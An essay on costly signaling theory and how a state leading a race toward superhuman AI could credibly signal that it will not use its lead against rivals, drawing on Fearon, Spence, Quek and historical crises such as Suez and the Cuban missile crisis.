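# Tying Hands and Reducible Costs: How Rivals in a Technology Race Can Signal Restraint

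## Why promises of restraint are doubted, and four kinds of costly signal

Costly signaling makes a statement believable by attaching a cost to it. Economists and political scientists developed the idea mainly to explain how job applicants show their ability and how states show that they are willing to fight. The same reasoning applies when a state or company wants to show that it will hold back. The leader in a technology race may have good reason to do so, because rivals who fear how it will use its lead may cut corners to catch up, or attack while they still can.

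*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States is about to acquire AI systems that can outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, well before any other country does. Foreign governments fear that these systems would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on rivals with little risk of effective retaliation. The United States promises not to "trample" its rivals, Patell and Guest's word for using the lead to threaten another country's survival, but the rivals do not believe the promise. If they think the danger is grave enough, they may accept the risk of nuclear escalation and start a preventive war, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later.

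Researchers disagree about whether AI could give anyone such an advantage. Patell and Guest think this is far from clear, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives a country that alone develops superintelligence a more than 50 percent chance of gaining the advantage. But fear of such an advantage could be enough to start a war, so the leader has a selfish reason to calm that fear. A government also cannot count on rivals to treat private AI companies as separate from the state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power.

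### Two reasons for doubt

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states led by rational people ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement always exists that both would prefer to fighting. He found two main obstacles to reaching it, and both also apply to promises of restraint.

One reason is private information. A state knows how willing it is to fight, but its opponent does not, and the state may gain by lying about it. Fearon models this with a state A that decides how much to take from a state B, without knowing what a war would cost B. B can announce anything without penalty. If A took less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, including a B that would never fight, and A would learn nothing from it. A therefore does best to make the same demand whatever B says. Something close to this happened in July 1914. The Russian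 foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but German leaders discounted it because an insincere one would have sounded the same.

A promise not to exploit a lead is hard to believe because an aggressive leader would make the same promise as a restrained one. AI makes the problem worse, because outsiders can estimate the size of a data center from satellite images but cannot easily tell what software runs inside it, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out.

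The other obstacle is a commitment problem, which remains even when neither side hides anything. To show this, Fearon lets power change over time. Suppose that A and B divide something worth 1 in every period, and that each values a payoff one period away at 0.9 of the same payoff today. A would win a war now with a probability of 0.5, and from the next period on with a probability of 0.9. The winner takes everything from then on, but fighting lowers B's total payoff by 0.5 and A's by some amount too. An even split kept up forever would be worth 5 to each side. Fighting now is worth 4.5 to B and less than 5 to A, so both prefer the split. But from the second period A can demand 0.95 in every period, because B would do no better by fighting a much stronger opponent. Even if A hands over everything in the first period, B gets only 1.45 in total, so B attacks now.

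The general condition for a preventive attack in this model is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is what war costs the declining state, and δ is the weight on the next period (0.9 above). Roughly, the declining state attacks when its expected loss of power is large compared with the cost of a war. Fearon stresses that it need not fear a later attack. It fears the peace it will have to accept. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, later traced preventive war and preemptive attack to a common mechanism.

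The two obstacles call for different remedies. Better intelligence, or leaders who open their files, would help with private information, but neither would have helped B, which already knew A's motives. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that AI might eventually make lie detection good enough to show whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign. Knowing their intentions at signing would be very useful, but it wouldn't show what they will have reason to do once no one can stop them.

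In Fearon's model of commitment, a state's opportunities change but its motives stay fixed. Patell and Guest add that motives may change too. Governments lose elections, officials leave, and people who gain overwhelming power for the first time may want new things. A rival could therefore judge the present American government's motives correctly and still be in danger from the next one.

Real rivals are less certain than B in the model, which helps the sender. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would want to trample them. They may also expect to catch up eventually. Patell and Guest argue that under such conditions a promise only has to raise the rival's confidence enough that preventive war does not look like the better choice, even if the promise is not fully convincing.

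### Types and equilibria

Game theorists use the word *type* for what a sender privately wants or is. Here the sender is either restrained or aggressive, and the receiver is a rival who doesn't know which and must decide whether to believe the sender's promise. The standard account of how a signal can reveal a type is *Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), which uses the example of an employer who cannot tell good applicants from mediocre ones.

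Suppose half of the applicants will produce 1 for the employer and half will produce 2. Schooling teaches nothing useful in this example, but it is harder for the less productive applicants, costing them 1 per unit compared with 0.5 for the more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. The more productive applicants enroll because schooling costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. The less productive would have to bear a cost of 1.5 for the same raise, so they don't enroll. The employer is therefore right to treat schooling as a sign of productivity, and nobody has a reason to change anything. This is a *separating equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which different types send different signals, so that the signal reveals the type. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units produces one.

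If the threshold is lowered to 0.4 units, everybody enrolls. The employer notices that graduates are no better than the average applicant and pays them the average, 1.5. The less productive applicants still gain from enrolling, since they keep 1.1 after their costs and would get 1 without schooling. The outcome is stable again, but the employer can no longer learn anything from the certificate. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which all types send the same signal. Types can also pool by sending no signal. In an example from the textbook chapter *Signalling*, both types of worker choose no education.

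Spence concluded from this that a signal must cost more for the type that the receiver is trying to screen out. Even a costly gesture of restraint will not distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one if it costs both the same and both gain equally from being believed, because either both will make it or neither will.

### From Schelling to Fearon

People tied their own hands long before anyone had a theory of it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, notes that Greek city-states in the Peloponnesian Wars sometimes exchanged hostages to back a peace agreement, since whoever broke it could expect the other side to kill the hostages it held. The modern theory began in the 1950s with the economist Thomas Schelling. The United States had threatened nuclear war in reply to even minor attacks on its allies, but the threat was hard to believe because such a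 war would also have destroyed the United States. Schelling argued that a government can make a commitment credible by making it impossible, or very costly, to back out. He saw the small American garrison in West Berlin as a way of doing this. It could not have stopped a Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war.

Spence borrowed the term "signal" from Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, and Fearon later applied the economics of signaling to states. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly: by tying their hands, so that they suffer later if they don't follow through, or by sinking costs at the start, as when they pay to mobilize troops. Most later research on states adopted this distinction. Reiter thinks it misdescribes what governments do.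 He argues that they avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war.

### Four kinds of cost

Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in both timing and conditions. The sender incurs a sunk cost in advance, whatever happens next, but incurs a tied-hands cost later and only if it fails to follow through. Varying timing and conditions separately gives four combinations, two of which had no name.

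| | Owed whatever the sender does | Depends on what the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid in advance** | Sunk cost: building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which lower the losses if war comes |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost: running that base year after year | Tied-hands cost: punishment by voters if a leader abandons a public threat |

A *sunk cost* is one the sender cannot recover after incurring it. The pure case is burning money in public, which does not change the sender's later choices and can impress the receiver only as evidence of how much the sender cares. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) examined the examples of pure sunk costs that scholars commonly give and found almost no clear-cut ones. They argue that a state with money to spend would rather use it to improve its chances in a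 war or to cover some of the war's costs early.

An *installment cost* falls due in the future whatever the sender does, in one payment or in many. It can be the larger part of a signal, as in Quek's example of a base. Special facilities for holding nuclear weapons at existing European air bases cost 384 million dollars in total, and he estimates that keeping nuclear weapons at a single base costs about 260 million dollars a year. Some installments are unavoidable, such as when dismantling a structure would cost more than maintaining it. Others are only planned, and the sender may stop paying. A receiver who suspects this needs further assurance that the payments will continue, so the sender may also have to tie its hands.

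A *reducible cost* is one the sender incurs up front and can offset or recover later by keeping its word. For example, a state that threatens war might build shelters, which cost money now but save lives if it fights. If it was bluffing and backs down, it has spent money on shelters it did not need. A sender incurs a *tied-hands cost* later, and only if it breaks its word. The best-known form is the audience cost, the penalty that voters, allies or other onlookers impose on a leader who breaks a public commitment.

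If the price is 10 in all four cases and the sender can recover a reducible cost in full, a sender that breaks its word loses 10 in every case. One that keeps its word still loses 10 with a sunk or an installment cost, but nothing with a reducible or a tied-hands cost. Only the last two, in the right-hand column, therefore give the sender a reason to keep its word when the time comes, which is what a commitment problem requires. The other two can at most reveal the sender's type, and Patell and Guest argue that they fail even at that when a decisive lead is at stake, because an aggressive sender would gladly pay them.

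The two conditional costs differ in timing. When a sender with tied hands breaks its promise, someone still has to punish it, and by then it may be too powerful to punish. With a reducible cost, the sender has already paid, and if it breaks its promise it simply doesn't get the money back.

Actual signals usually mix several of these costs. The nuclear base combines a sunk cost with an installment cost. Troop mobilization, the textbook example of sinking costs, also improves the odds of winning and risks the government's reputation. Quek treats the four kinds as ideal types that help distinguish the costs within a signal.

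### Holding back in development and in use

A sender can promise restraint in development, which means building the technology more slowly or leaving part of it unbuilt. Or it can promise restraint in use, which means building the technology but not using the resulting lead against its rivals. Patell and Guest deal only with restraint in use, setting aside proposals to preserve an international balance of AI capabilities or to refrain from building superintelligence at all.

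The two promises affect Fearon's obstacles differently. Restraint in development limits the shift in power itself, so the sender may never become strong enough to break its word safely. Fearon noted that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. But an honest sender gives up the benefits of the technology and may fall behind a third party that does not hold back. An honest sender gives up much less by promising restraint in use, since it never wanted to dominate anyone. But the shift in power goes ahead, and the promise has to hold afterwards, when the sender has least to fear from breaking it. Rivals also cannot check this promise in advance, because it concerns a decision the sender has not yet made, whereas they can at least look for evidence that a country is building something.

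### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Almost all of the theory so far developed from the study of resolve, the willingness to carry out a threat, and it cannot simply be reversed to explain restraint. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) compares the two. A state bargaining over disputed territory wants to seem harder to satisfy than it is, so that the other side will concede more, while a state seeking to reassure wants to seem easier to live with than it may be. The reassuring state has that motive only if the receiver is unsure of its goals and could protect itself in ways that hurt the sender, such as containment or preventive war. The leader in an AI race faces this kind of receiver.

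A shift in power makes a rising state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. A state that receives a threat can expect the rising state to be even more willing to fight once it is stronger. But peaceful behavior may show only that the rising state is still weak. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers could not take much comfort from this, because a hostile China would have behaved the same way to avoid containment and keep its economy growing.

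Honest states also give up more to signal restraint than to signal resolve. A state that really will fight loses nothing by staking its leader's reputation on a threat, because it never expects to back down. But the usual gestures of reassurance, such as cutting forces or passing up an easy gain in territory, leave even a peaceful state more exposed to third parties. Honest states therefore hesitate to make large gestures, and aggressive states can easily copy small ones. Domestic audiences also help less, since a hawkish public may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival. Yoder bases this on a survey of the mechanisms that scholars have proposed. He does not count how often states use each one, which he calls an empirical question.

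Rivals may also doubt a signal because they can't tell which interest or motive lies behind it. In a bargaining contest, a state gains by admitting which issues it cares about most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its stand on Berlin more believable. A state that wants to reassure its rivals has the opposite incentive and will attribute anything alarming to some local concern. China's push for control in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources or national identity, which matters little to Washington, or an interest in regional military power and control of shipping, which matters a great deal. A pause in AI development would be similarly ambiguous, since the developer may be holding back or may have run into technical trouble.

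In models with shifting power, signals can still be partly credible, and Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. The receiver can make these signals more credible, for example by applying limited containment however well the rising state behaves, because a hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly.

Reducible costs are less naturally suited to signaling restraint than resolve. A state that buys weapons to back up a threat can use them if it has to fight, which offsets some of their cost. A state that honestly commits to military restraint mostly becomes more vulnerable and gets no comparable benefit, so someone has to arrange a benefit for keeping the promise if the cost is to be reducible. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and returns it only if agreed conditions are met. The United States would recover its deposit if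 it left its rivals alone.

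## How tying hands makes a promise costly to break

A leader who ties her hands changes what she will want to do later. Fearon analyzed the consequences using a game between a defender, which holds something of value, and a challenger, which may try to take it. The defender sends the signal, which backs a threat to fight rather than a promise of restraint.

### The game with tied hands and with sunk costs

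Quek sets out the game's moves in a supplement to his article. At the start, each state learns how much it values the issue, but not how much the other does. The defender chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it doesn't, the defender keeps what it has and the game ends. If it does, the defender must either fight or back down. If there is a war, the defender wins with probability p, and each side bears its own costs of fighting.

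When the defender has tied its hands, m is the penalty for backing down. A defender that values the issue at v and would lose c in a war can expect pv − c from fighting and −m from backing down. It therefore fights when

pv − c ≥ −m

If m is a sunk cost, it does not affect this choice. The defender fights only if pv − c is at least zero, just as it would without a signal.

Suppose p is 0.5 and war would cost the defender 40. A defender that values the issue at 50 expects 25 − 40 = −15 from a war, so it would normally back down. If it has staked 30 on standing firm, it prefers to fight, because losing 15 is better than losing 30.

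Whether the stake is worth making depends on the challenger. Suppose that each state's value for the issue is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and that the challenger would lose 30 by fighting a war, whether or not it won. If it expects the defender to fight, it goes ahead only if it values the issue at more than 60, because only then is an even chance of winning worth more than 30. The defender therefore faces a 40 percent chance of a challenge. If the challenger expects the defender to back down, it always goes ahead.

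The game now has an equilibrium in which every defender with a value of 20 or more stakes 30, while the others stake nothing and give way. If a defender with a value of 10 also staked 30, it would have a 60 percent chance of keeping the issue, worth 6 on average, and a 40 percent chance of having to back down and lose 30, a loss of 12 on average. Bluffing would leave it 6 worse off on average, so it stakes nothing. This illustrates one of Fearon's two main results, that in equilibrium leaders never create a cost and then fail to respond to a challenge. He found the same for sunk costs.

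In the sunk-cost version, only defenders with a value of 80 or more are willing to fight, because sending the signal doesn't affect their later decision. The signal also has to cost more. A defender with a value just under 80 that copied the signal would have a 60 percent chance of keeping the issue, for an average gain of almost 48, so the signal has to cost 48 to deter it.

| | Tied hands | Sunk cost |
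|---|---|---|
| **Size of the signal** | 30, due only if the defender backs down | 48, due at once |
| **Defenders that send it** | Those with a value of 20 or more (80 percent) | Those with a value of 80 or more (20 percent) |
| **Chance of war** | 32 percent | 8 percent |
| **Defender's average payoff** | 25.6 | 1.6 |

The table illustrates Fearon's other main result, that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a greater risk of war. A tied-hands signal imposes no penalty on a defender that stands firm, so many more defenders can use it. But defenders with values between 20 and 80, which would have given way without the penalty, now fight any challenger that comes despite the signal.

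Fearon thought this might explain why many crises look like competitions in creating audience costs. But he found it puzzling that real leaders often make vaguely threatening statements and later back down, which leaders in the model never do.

### Mobilization does both

Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing troops, Fearon's example of sinking costs, also ties hands, because it improves the odds of winning and so makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down. He found that bluffing is possible in equilibrium when mobilizing has both effects.

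A slight change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the defender has no reputation to stake but can spend 35 on troops that raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. Even a challenger that values the issue at 100 would now expect to lose 20 by fighting. A defender that values the issue at 42 would still back down rather than fight, because 0.9 × 42 is less than the 40 that war would cost. But every defender with a value above 35 buys the troops, and only about one in seven of them is bluffing. No challenger therefore takes the risk, and the bluffer spends 35 to keep something worth 42.

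Slantchev's own model also lets the opponent arm, which creates a further danger. An earlier draft, *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace* (Slantchev 2004), describes how two states unsure of each other may both mobilize enough to become willing to fight, but not enough to make the other give way. They may then go to war even though they now understand each other perfectly. Slantchev illustrates this with China's entry into the Korean War.

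Any government can mobilize, whether or not it answers to voters. But mobilization ties hands by making war more attractive. A sender that wants to promise peace needs the opposite, so it relies more on political penalties.

### Where the penalty comes from

In Fearon's game the defender chooses the size of the penalty, m, but in real politics somebody has to impose it. In his 1994 article on domestic audiences, which introduced the term *audience costs*, Fearon gave that role mainly to the leader's own public. A leader who gives up a disputed territory loses it whether or not she threatened to fight for it. The audience cost is what she also loses because she made the threat.

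Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, list several explanations from earlier research for why voters would care about the threat itself. Voters may feel that the leader has dishonored the country, or conclude that she is incompetent. They may worry that other governments will stop believing their country. They may even punish her because a leader who expects punishment at home can drive a harder bargain abroad.

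Breaking a promise can also hurt a state's standing with foreign audiences. In Schelling's account of alliances, a state that abandons one ally damages its credibility with all the others. Reiter doubts that governments really take this risk. He finds that every alliance formed since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty.

Tarar and Leventoğlu question whether audience costs reveal anything about the leader. Fearon's game treats the disputed issue as indivisible, but states can usually divide what they disagree about. Suppose two states are bargaining over something worth 1, each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.2 by fighting. Any split that gives the first state between 0.3 and 0.7 is better for both than war. If its leader publicly vows to accept no less than 0.5, and would suffer heavily for breaking the vow,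 the other side has to offer at least 0.5. A leader who would privately have settled for 0.3 gains from making the same vow, so the other side can't tell from it how resolved she is. A more resolved leader can set herself apart only by demanding so much that the other side prefers war.

In their model, public commitments can still prevent some wars by pushing the other side to make a better offer, even though they give it no information. The lack of information matters less for a sender with a commitment problem, which mainly needs a reason to keep its word.

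### The search for audience costs in real crises

If audience costs are large, leaders will foresee them and avoid situations where they would incur them, so researchers will see few leaders incur them. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that some scholars have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 for evidence that publics punish leaders who back down from threats. They concentrated on the crises that should have been easiest for the theory to explain, such as those with a clear ultimatum. The most convincing evidence would have been a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to take it. They could not find a clear case of this.

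Their best example of an unfulfilled ultimatum is the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalized the canal, Britain and France, secretly working with Israel, demanded that Egypt pull its forces back and let them occupy positions along the canal. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within days under American financial pressure. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had publicly failed to carry out his threat. Yet shortly after the cease-fire, 53 percent of British respondents agreed with his handling of the crisis. In December, 53 percent thought Britain had been right to accept the cease-fire, and 34 percent thought the operation should have continued. Eden resigned in January. Snyder and Borghard attribute this to his health, though they allow that some hawkish Conservatives may have gently pushed him. His party increased its majority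 at the next election.

Eden's accountability to voters made his threat less believable, because much of the British public opposed it. In September, 49 percent had opposed threatening to send troops and 34 percent had supported it. The opposition Labour Party attacked Eden for using force, but hardly anyone attacked him for damaging the credibility of British threats. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, paid attention to British public opinion. After seeing film of a large antiwar rally in London, he gave up plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war.

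Britain and France did carry out part of their threat, but Snyder and Borghard argue that a token use of force should leave a leader more exposed, since it adds to the commitment without fulfilling it.

President Jimmy Carter did suffer at home over the American hostages in Iran, but Snyder and Borghard don't think broken threats were the reason. In November 1979, 70 percent of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal if Iran put the hostages on trial. By the middle of March 1980, 60 percent thought Carter should have taken stronger action to free them. He didn't threaten to use force to free them until April. The public had become hawkish first and pushed him into making those threats, so it would probably have punished a weak policy even if he had threatened nothing.

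Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters judge a policy mainly by its substance. They find that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves, because they want to learn more about the opponent before committing to a war. They describe audience costs as minor and find them only in a few cases where the public was already hawkish.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar view in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), after studying great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. The teaching notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* list twelve of them, from a Franco-German war scare in 1875 to the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958 to 1962. He asked in particular whether the opponent understood that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down, and found little sign that this had mattered.

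Trachtenberg later examined President John F. Kennedy's Vietnam policy in *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2014). Kennedy spoke in public as though the United States would never let South Vietnam fall, but Trachtenberg argues that he did not feel bound by these statements. In the same collection, Bronwyn Lewis argues that Richard Nixon made similar pledges while seeking only a decent interval before South Vietnam's collapse. Richard Betts, a commentator in the collection, was "half convinced", noting that planning to withdraw without a victory is not the same as planning to accept defeat.

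Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, was not persuaded by these findings. He saw a tension between Trachtenberg's claims that leaders avoid binding themselves in public and that opponents ignore them when they do. Leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments unless those commitments were binding, and an opponent would be foolish to ignore a binding commitment. Slantchev also found support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted a settlement that Germans saw as humiliating. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898 between Britain and France, the British prime minister published diplomatic papers, perhaps hoping to calm the public, but they caused such an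 outcry that he could no longer make even minor concessions.

Slantchev adds that Fearon's model does not show that democracies make more credible threats. Fearon offered that claim only as a working hypothesis about who faces the larger costs. But Slantchev shares some of the critics' doubts. In the model, the penalty can grow until a leader prefers war to a concession, and he thinks leaders seldom have that much power to bind themselves.

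Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, question whether archives could settle the matter. A leader who plans to use public anger as leverage has good reason not to write the plan down, since voters who learned of it might not react as planned. So historians' failure to find such a plan doesn't show that no leader had one. But Gartzke and Lupu are also skeptical of the theory, because it requires the public to know what its leader promised and what happened afterwards, and most voters know little about foreign policy.

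Statistical work gives the theory more support. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs for individual countries. Higher costs make a country more likely to start disputes, because it can expect its opponents to back down, but they also discourage others from starting disputes with it. On balance, the estimates imply that higher costs would make the world more peaceful. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* reports such costs under several kinds of government, with larger ones in democracies. But both studies' estimates rely on the assumption that leaders anticipate these costs, which the historians dispute.

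The critics have cast more doubt on the existence of large penalties for mere inconsistency than on political costs in general. Even in their accounts, leaders worry about voters, and voters sometimes punish them. Voters seem to punish a broken commitment most reliably when they wanted the leader to keep it.

### From threats to promises

Snyder and Borghard studied only threats and noted that the theory generally treats promises differently, but Fearon's condition is easy to adapt. If breaking a promise of restraint would gain the leader g, she keeps it when the penalty m is at least as large as g. In the example above, a penalty of 15 was enough to hold a defender with a value of 50 to its threat, because it expected to lose 15 by fighting. To hold a leader to a promise of restraint, the penalty must be at least as large as everything she could gain by using her lead, and a decisive lead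 may also leave no one able to impose it.

Tying hands has an advantage when it backs a promise of restraint, because it binds a leader to keep the peace, whereas binding a leader to a threat makes war more likely. Reiter argues that governments avoid tying their hands, but his argument is about commitments to go to war, where inflexibility can do enormous harm. He expects governments to be more willing to tie their hands when credibility matters more to them than flexibility. Even a sender that promises restraint, however, may want some freedom to respond if its rival cheats.

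It is less clear who would punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint. Yoder warns that a hawkish public may let such a breach pass. The Suez polls fit that warning, since they suggest that voters would ask whether the new policy was a good one. A promise of restraint therefore needs support from people who would oppose an aggressive policy even without the promise, perhaps because they fear a war or distrust the technology. The promise may still help them by giving them a definite standard to hold the leader to.

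Foreign governments care for a different reason. Allies or neutral states may conclude that a government that broke its word to a rival could do the same to them, especially if the same lead would leave them defenseless too. The rival can also retaliate, as long as it is strong enough.

Even threats depend on such promises. A state that says "comply or we will attack" also implies that it will leave a compliant target alone. A commentary in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on coercion summarizes political scientist Todd Sechser's argument that targets resist powerful states partly because those states cannot credibly commit to restraining themselves, and that a reputation for resistance might deter the next demand.

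The rival must also understand where the penalty would come from. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research showing that people tend to see an opposing government as more united than it is, and to attribute its actions to its character when it is responding to pressure. A rival that thinks this way may discount the voters or allies who are supposed to hold the leader back.

Finally, leaders can talk their way out of commitments. Snyder and Borghard list some excuses a leader can give for not carrying out a threat, such as that the opponent's action was not the kind she had warned against, or that circumstances have changed. A leader who breaks a promise of restraint could use both, and could also claim that the rival cheated first. Precise terms would leave her fewer excuses, especially if someone outside her government decided whether she had broken them.

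## How reducible costs work

A reducible cost is one that a sender pays in advance and recovers by keeping its word. A government that means to go to war, for example, will need ammunition anyway, so buying some early adds little to its costs, whereas a government that is bluffing wastes the money. Quek built his account of reducible costs on this difference.

Such a payment makes the sender's word more credible in two ways. A sender that expected to back down would be reluctant to pay, so the payment is evidence that it intends to follow through. Paying also makes following through more attractive. Quek suspects that psychology strengthens this second effect, because people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain. His experiments, however, tested how receivers judge such signals, not how senders behave after paying.

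### Three ways to recover the payment

The simplest way is to pay part of the cost early. The defender in the earlier example would rather back down than fight, because a war would cost it 40 and leave it 15 worse off on average. If it has already bought 22 worth of the supplies that the war would require, fighting would cost it only another 18 and bring an expected gain of 7, so it prefers to fight. The war costs 40 in total whether the defender buys the supplies before or after the fighting starts, but buying them afterward is too late to deter anyone.

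Quek compares this to a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. He also cites the 1962 border crisis between China and India, when Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told his colleagues that a little fighting would help some people understand the situation. Altman and Quek call incurring costs early in this way "downpaying costs", and they think states prefer it to burning money.

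A sender can also pay for something that makes war less costly, such as bomb shelters or the evacuation of people who live near a disputed border. Carl Spaatz, who had led the United States Air Force, argued that shelter building in the Soviet Union could be one of the best indicators of Soviet intentions. Mobilizing early can have a similar effect if it produces the same army for less than mobilizing late would.

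The third way is political. A government that raises taxes to pay for defense may lose support at first. If war comes, voters may decide the government was right and forgive it. If the government backs down, they have less reason to forgive it, because they have paid for an army it was unwilling to use.

In each case the sender's cost of fighting falls while its odds of winning stay the same. Mobilization, as Fearon and Slantchev modeled it, differs because it changes the odds and therefore what the opponent can expect from a war. Weapons bought early will often both lower the cost of fighting and change the odds. Quek replies that the opponent may buy weapons of its own and restore the old balance, leaving only the lower cost.

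A harder problem for the receiver is that the sender may have wanted the purchase anyway. Shelters protect people if the other side attacks, so a government that would never carry out its threat might still build them. They make the threat more credible only to the extent that they are worth more to a government that fights than to one that gives way.

### Berlin and Cuba

Quek used reducible costs to explain a puzzle Jervis raised in 1970. Governments often signal resolve with measures that carry fairly low costs and do little to improve their military position. Opponents seem to pay attention to these signals, even though a skeptical opponent ought to ignore them.

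One of Jervis's examples was the Berlin crisis of 1961. President Kennedy asked Congress to expand the armed forces, started a civil defense program and made plans for fallout shelters. These steps were unlikely to help American troops in Berlin if fighting broke out during the crisis, but they would have reduced the losses from a war. Quek argues that this made Kennedy's threat to fight more believable. The measures went further than the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had expected. The next day he told the American official John McCloy that only a madman could declare war.

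The shelters fit the theory less well than they first appear to. Kennedy had announced them but not yet built them, and Quek himself treats the announcement of a new military base as an installment cost, because the payments come later. So at the height of the crisis, the United States had paid few costs that a war could have offset.

The United States made some of these preparations during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. When Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo, its base on the island. The evacuation would have reduced American losses in a war without making victory more likely. Soviet military intelligence later reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this report just before he wrote his 26 October letter proposing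 a peaceful settlement.

At about the same time, Khrushchev also received a report that American forces had moved to DEFCON 2, the alert level just below readiness for imminent nuclear war, and another from an American journalist, who had told Soviet agents that the United States was about to intervene in Cuba. Either could have alarmed him without the report about the hospitals. The blockade also had other kinds of costs, including the prospect of maintaining it for months. The episode fits Quek's account, but it can't show how much the reducible costs contributed.

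### How the payoffs differ

In the supplement to his article, Quek adds reducible costs to Fearon's game between a defender and a challenger. The defender pays m at the start and recovers a share s of it if it fights. With p, v and c as before, it fights when

pv − c ≥ −sm

If s is zero, the payment is a sunk cost and does not affect this decision. If s is 1, the condition is the same as for tied hands, but the two signals still differ when nobody challenges the defender. A defender that tied its hands then pays nothing, while one that used a reducible cost has already paid and cannot recover the money without a war.

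The table extends the earlier numerical example. For each kind of cost, it uses the smallest signal that bluffers would not copy, rounded where necessary.

| | Sunk cost | Reducible cost, half recovered | Reducible cost, fully recovered | Tied hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the signal if nobody challenges** | 48 | 30 | 22 | 0 |
| **Cost if the defender fights** | 48 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cost if the defender backs down** | 48 | 30 | 22 | 30 |
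| **Defenders that send the signal** | 20 percent | 50 percent | 64 percent | 80 percent |
| **Chance of war** | 8 percent | 20 percent | 25 percent | 32 percent |
| **Defender's average payoff** | 1.6 | 10 | 16.1 | 25.6 |

A fully recoverable payment of 22 is enough to deter bluffers, whereas a tied-hands penalty has to be 30, because a bluffer loses the 22 every time but would incur the penalty only if challenged. For example, a defender who values the issue at 36 would have a 60 percent chance of keeping it by bluffing. That chance is worth 21.6 on average, slightly less than the signal costs.

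Honest defenders still do worse with reducible costs than with tied hands, because in 60 percent of cases the signal works, no war follows, and they are left with supplies they never use. This is also why fewer of them send the signal. Quek suggests that reducible costs may communicate resolve with less added risk of war than tying hands, and the example is consistent with this. He leaves open whether this holds in other versions of the game.

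### From fighting to holding back

Quek's definition covers promises as well as threats, but in all three of his routes the sender recovers its costs by going to war. In Patell and Guest's reversed version, the leader in the AI race incurs costs in advance and recovers them by not exploiting its lead.

The original examples don't work for promises of restraint. If the leader built bomb shelters to support a promise of peace, its rivals would have more reason to worry, since its own population would suffer less if it broke the promise. Quek mentions in a note, without pursuing the idea, that some payments make a commitment more costly to fulfill and so less believable. Shelters create a closely related problem by making a promise of peace less costly to break.

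A restraint version needs a payment that is worth more to a sender that keeps its promise than to one that breaks it. Suppose the sender would gain g by exploiting its lead. If it recovers a share a of its payment m by keeping the promise and a share b even after breaking it, it keeps the promise when

(a − b)m ≥ g

If g is 100 and the sender gets its whole payment back by keeping its word and nothing otherwise, it must pay 100 to be believed. If keeping its word returns only half, it must pay 200, and an honest sender loses 100. If the payment goes into something generally useful, which returns 90 percent to a sender that keeps its promise and 80 percent to one that doesn't, the sender must pay 1,000. It would get back 900 by keeping its promise and 800 by breaking it, so only 100 of the payment gives it a reason to hold back.

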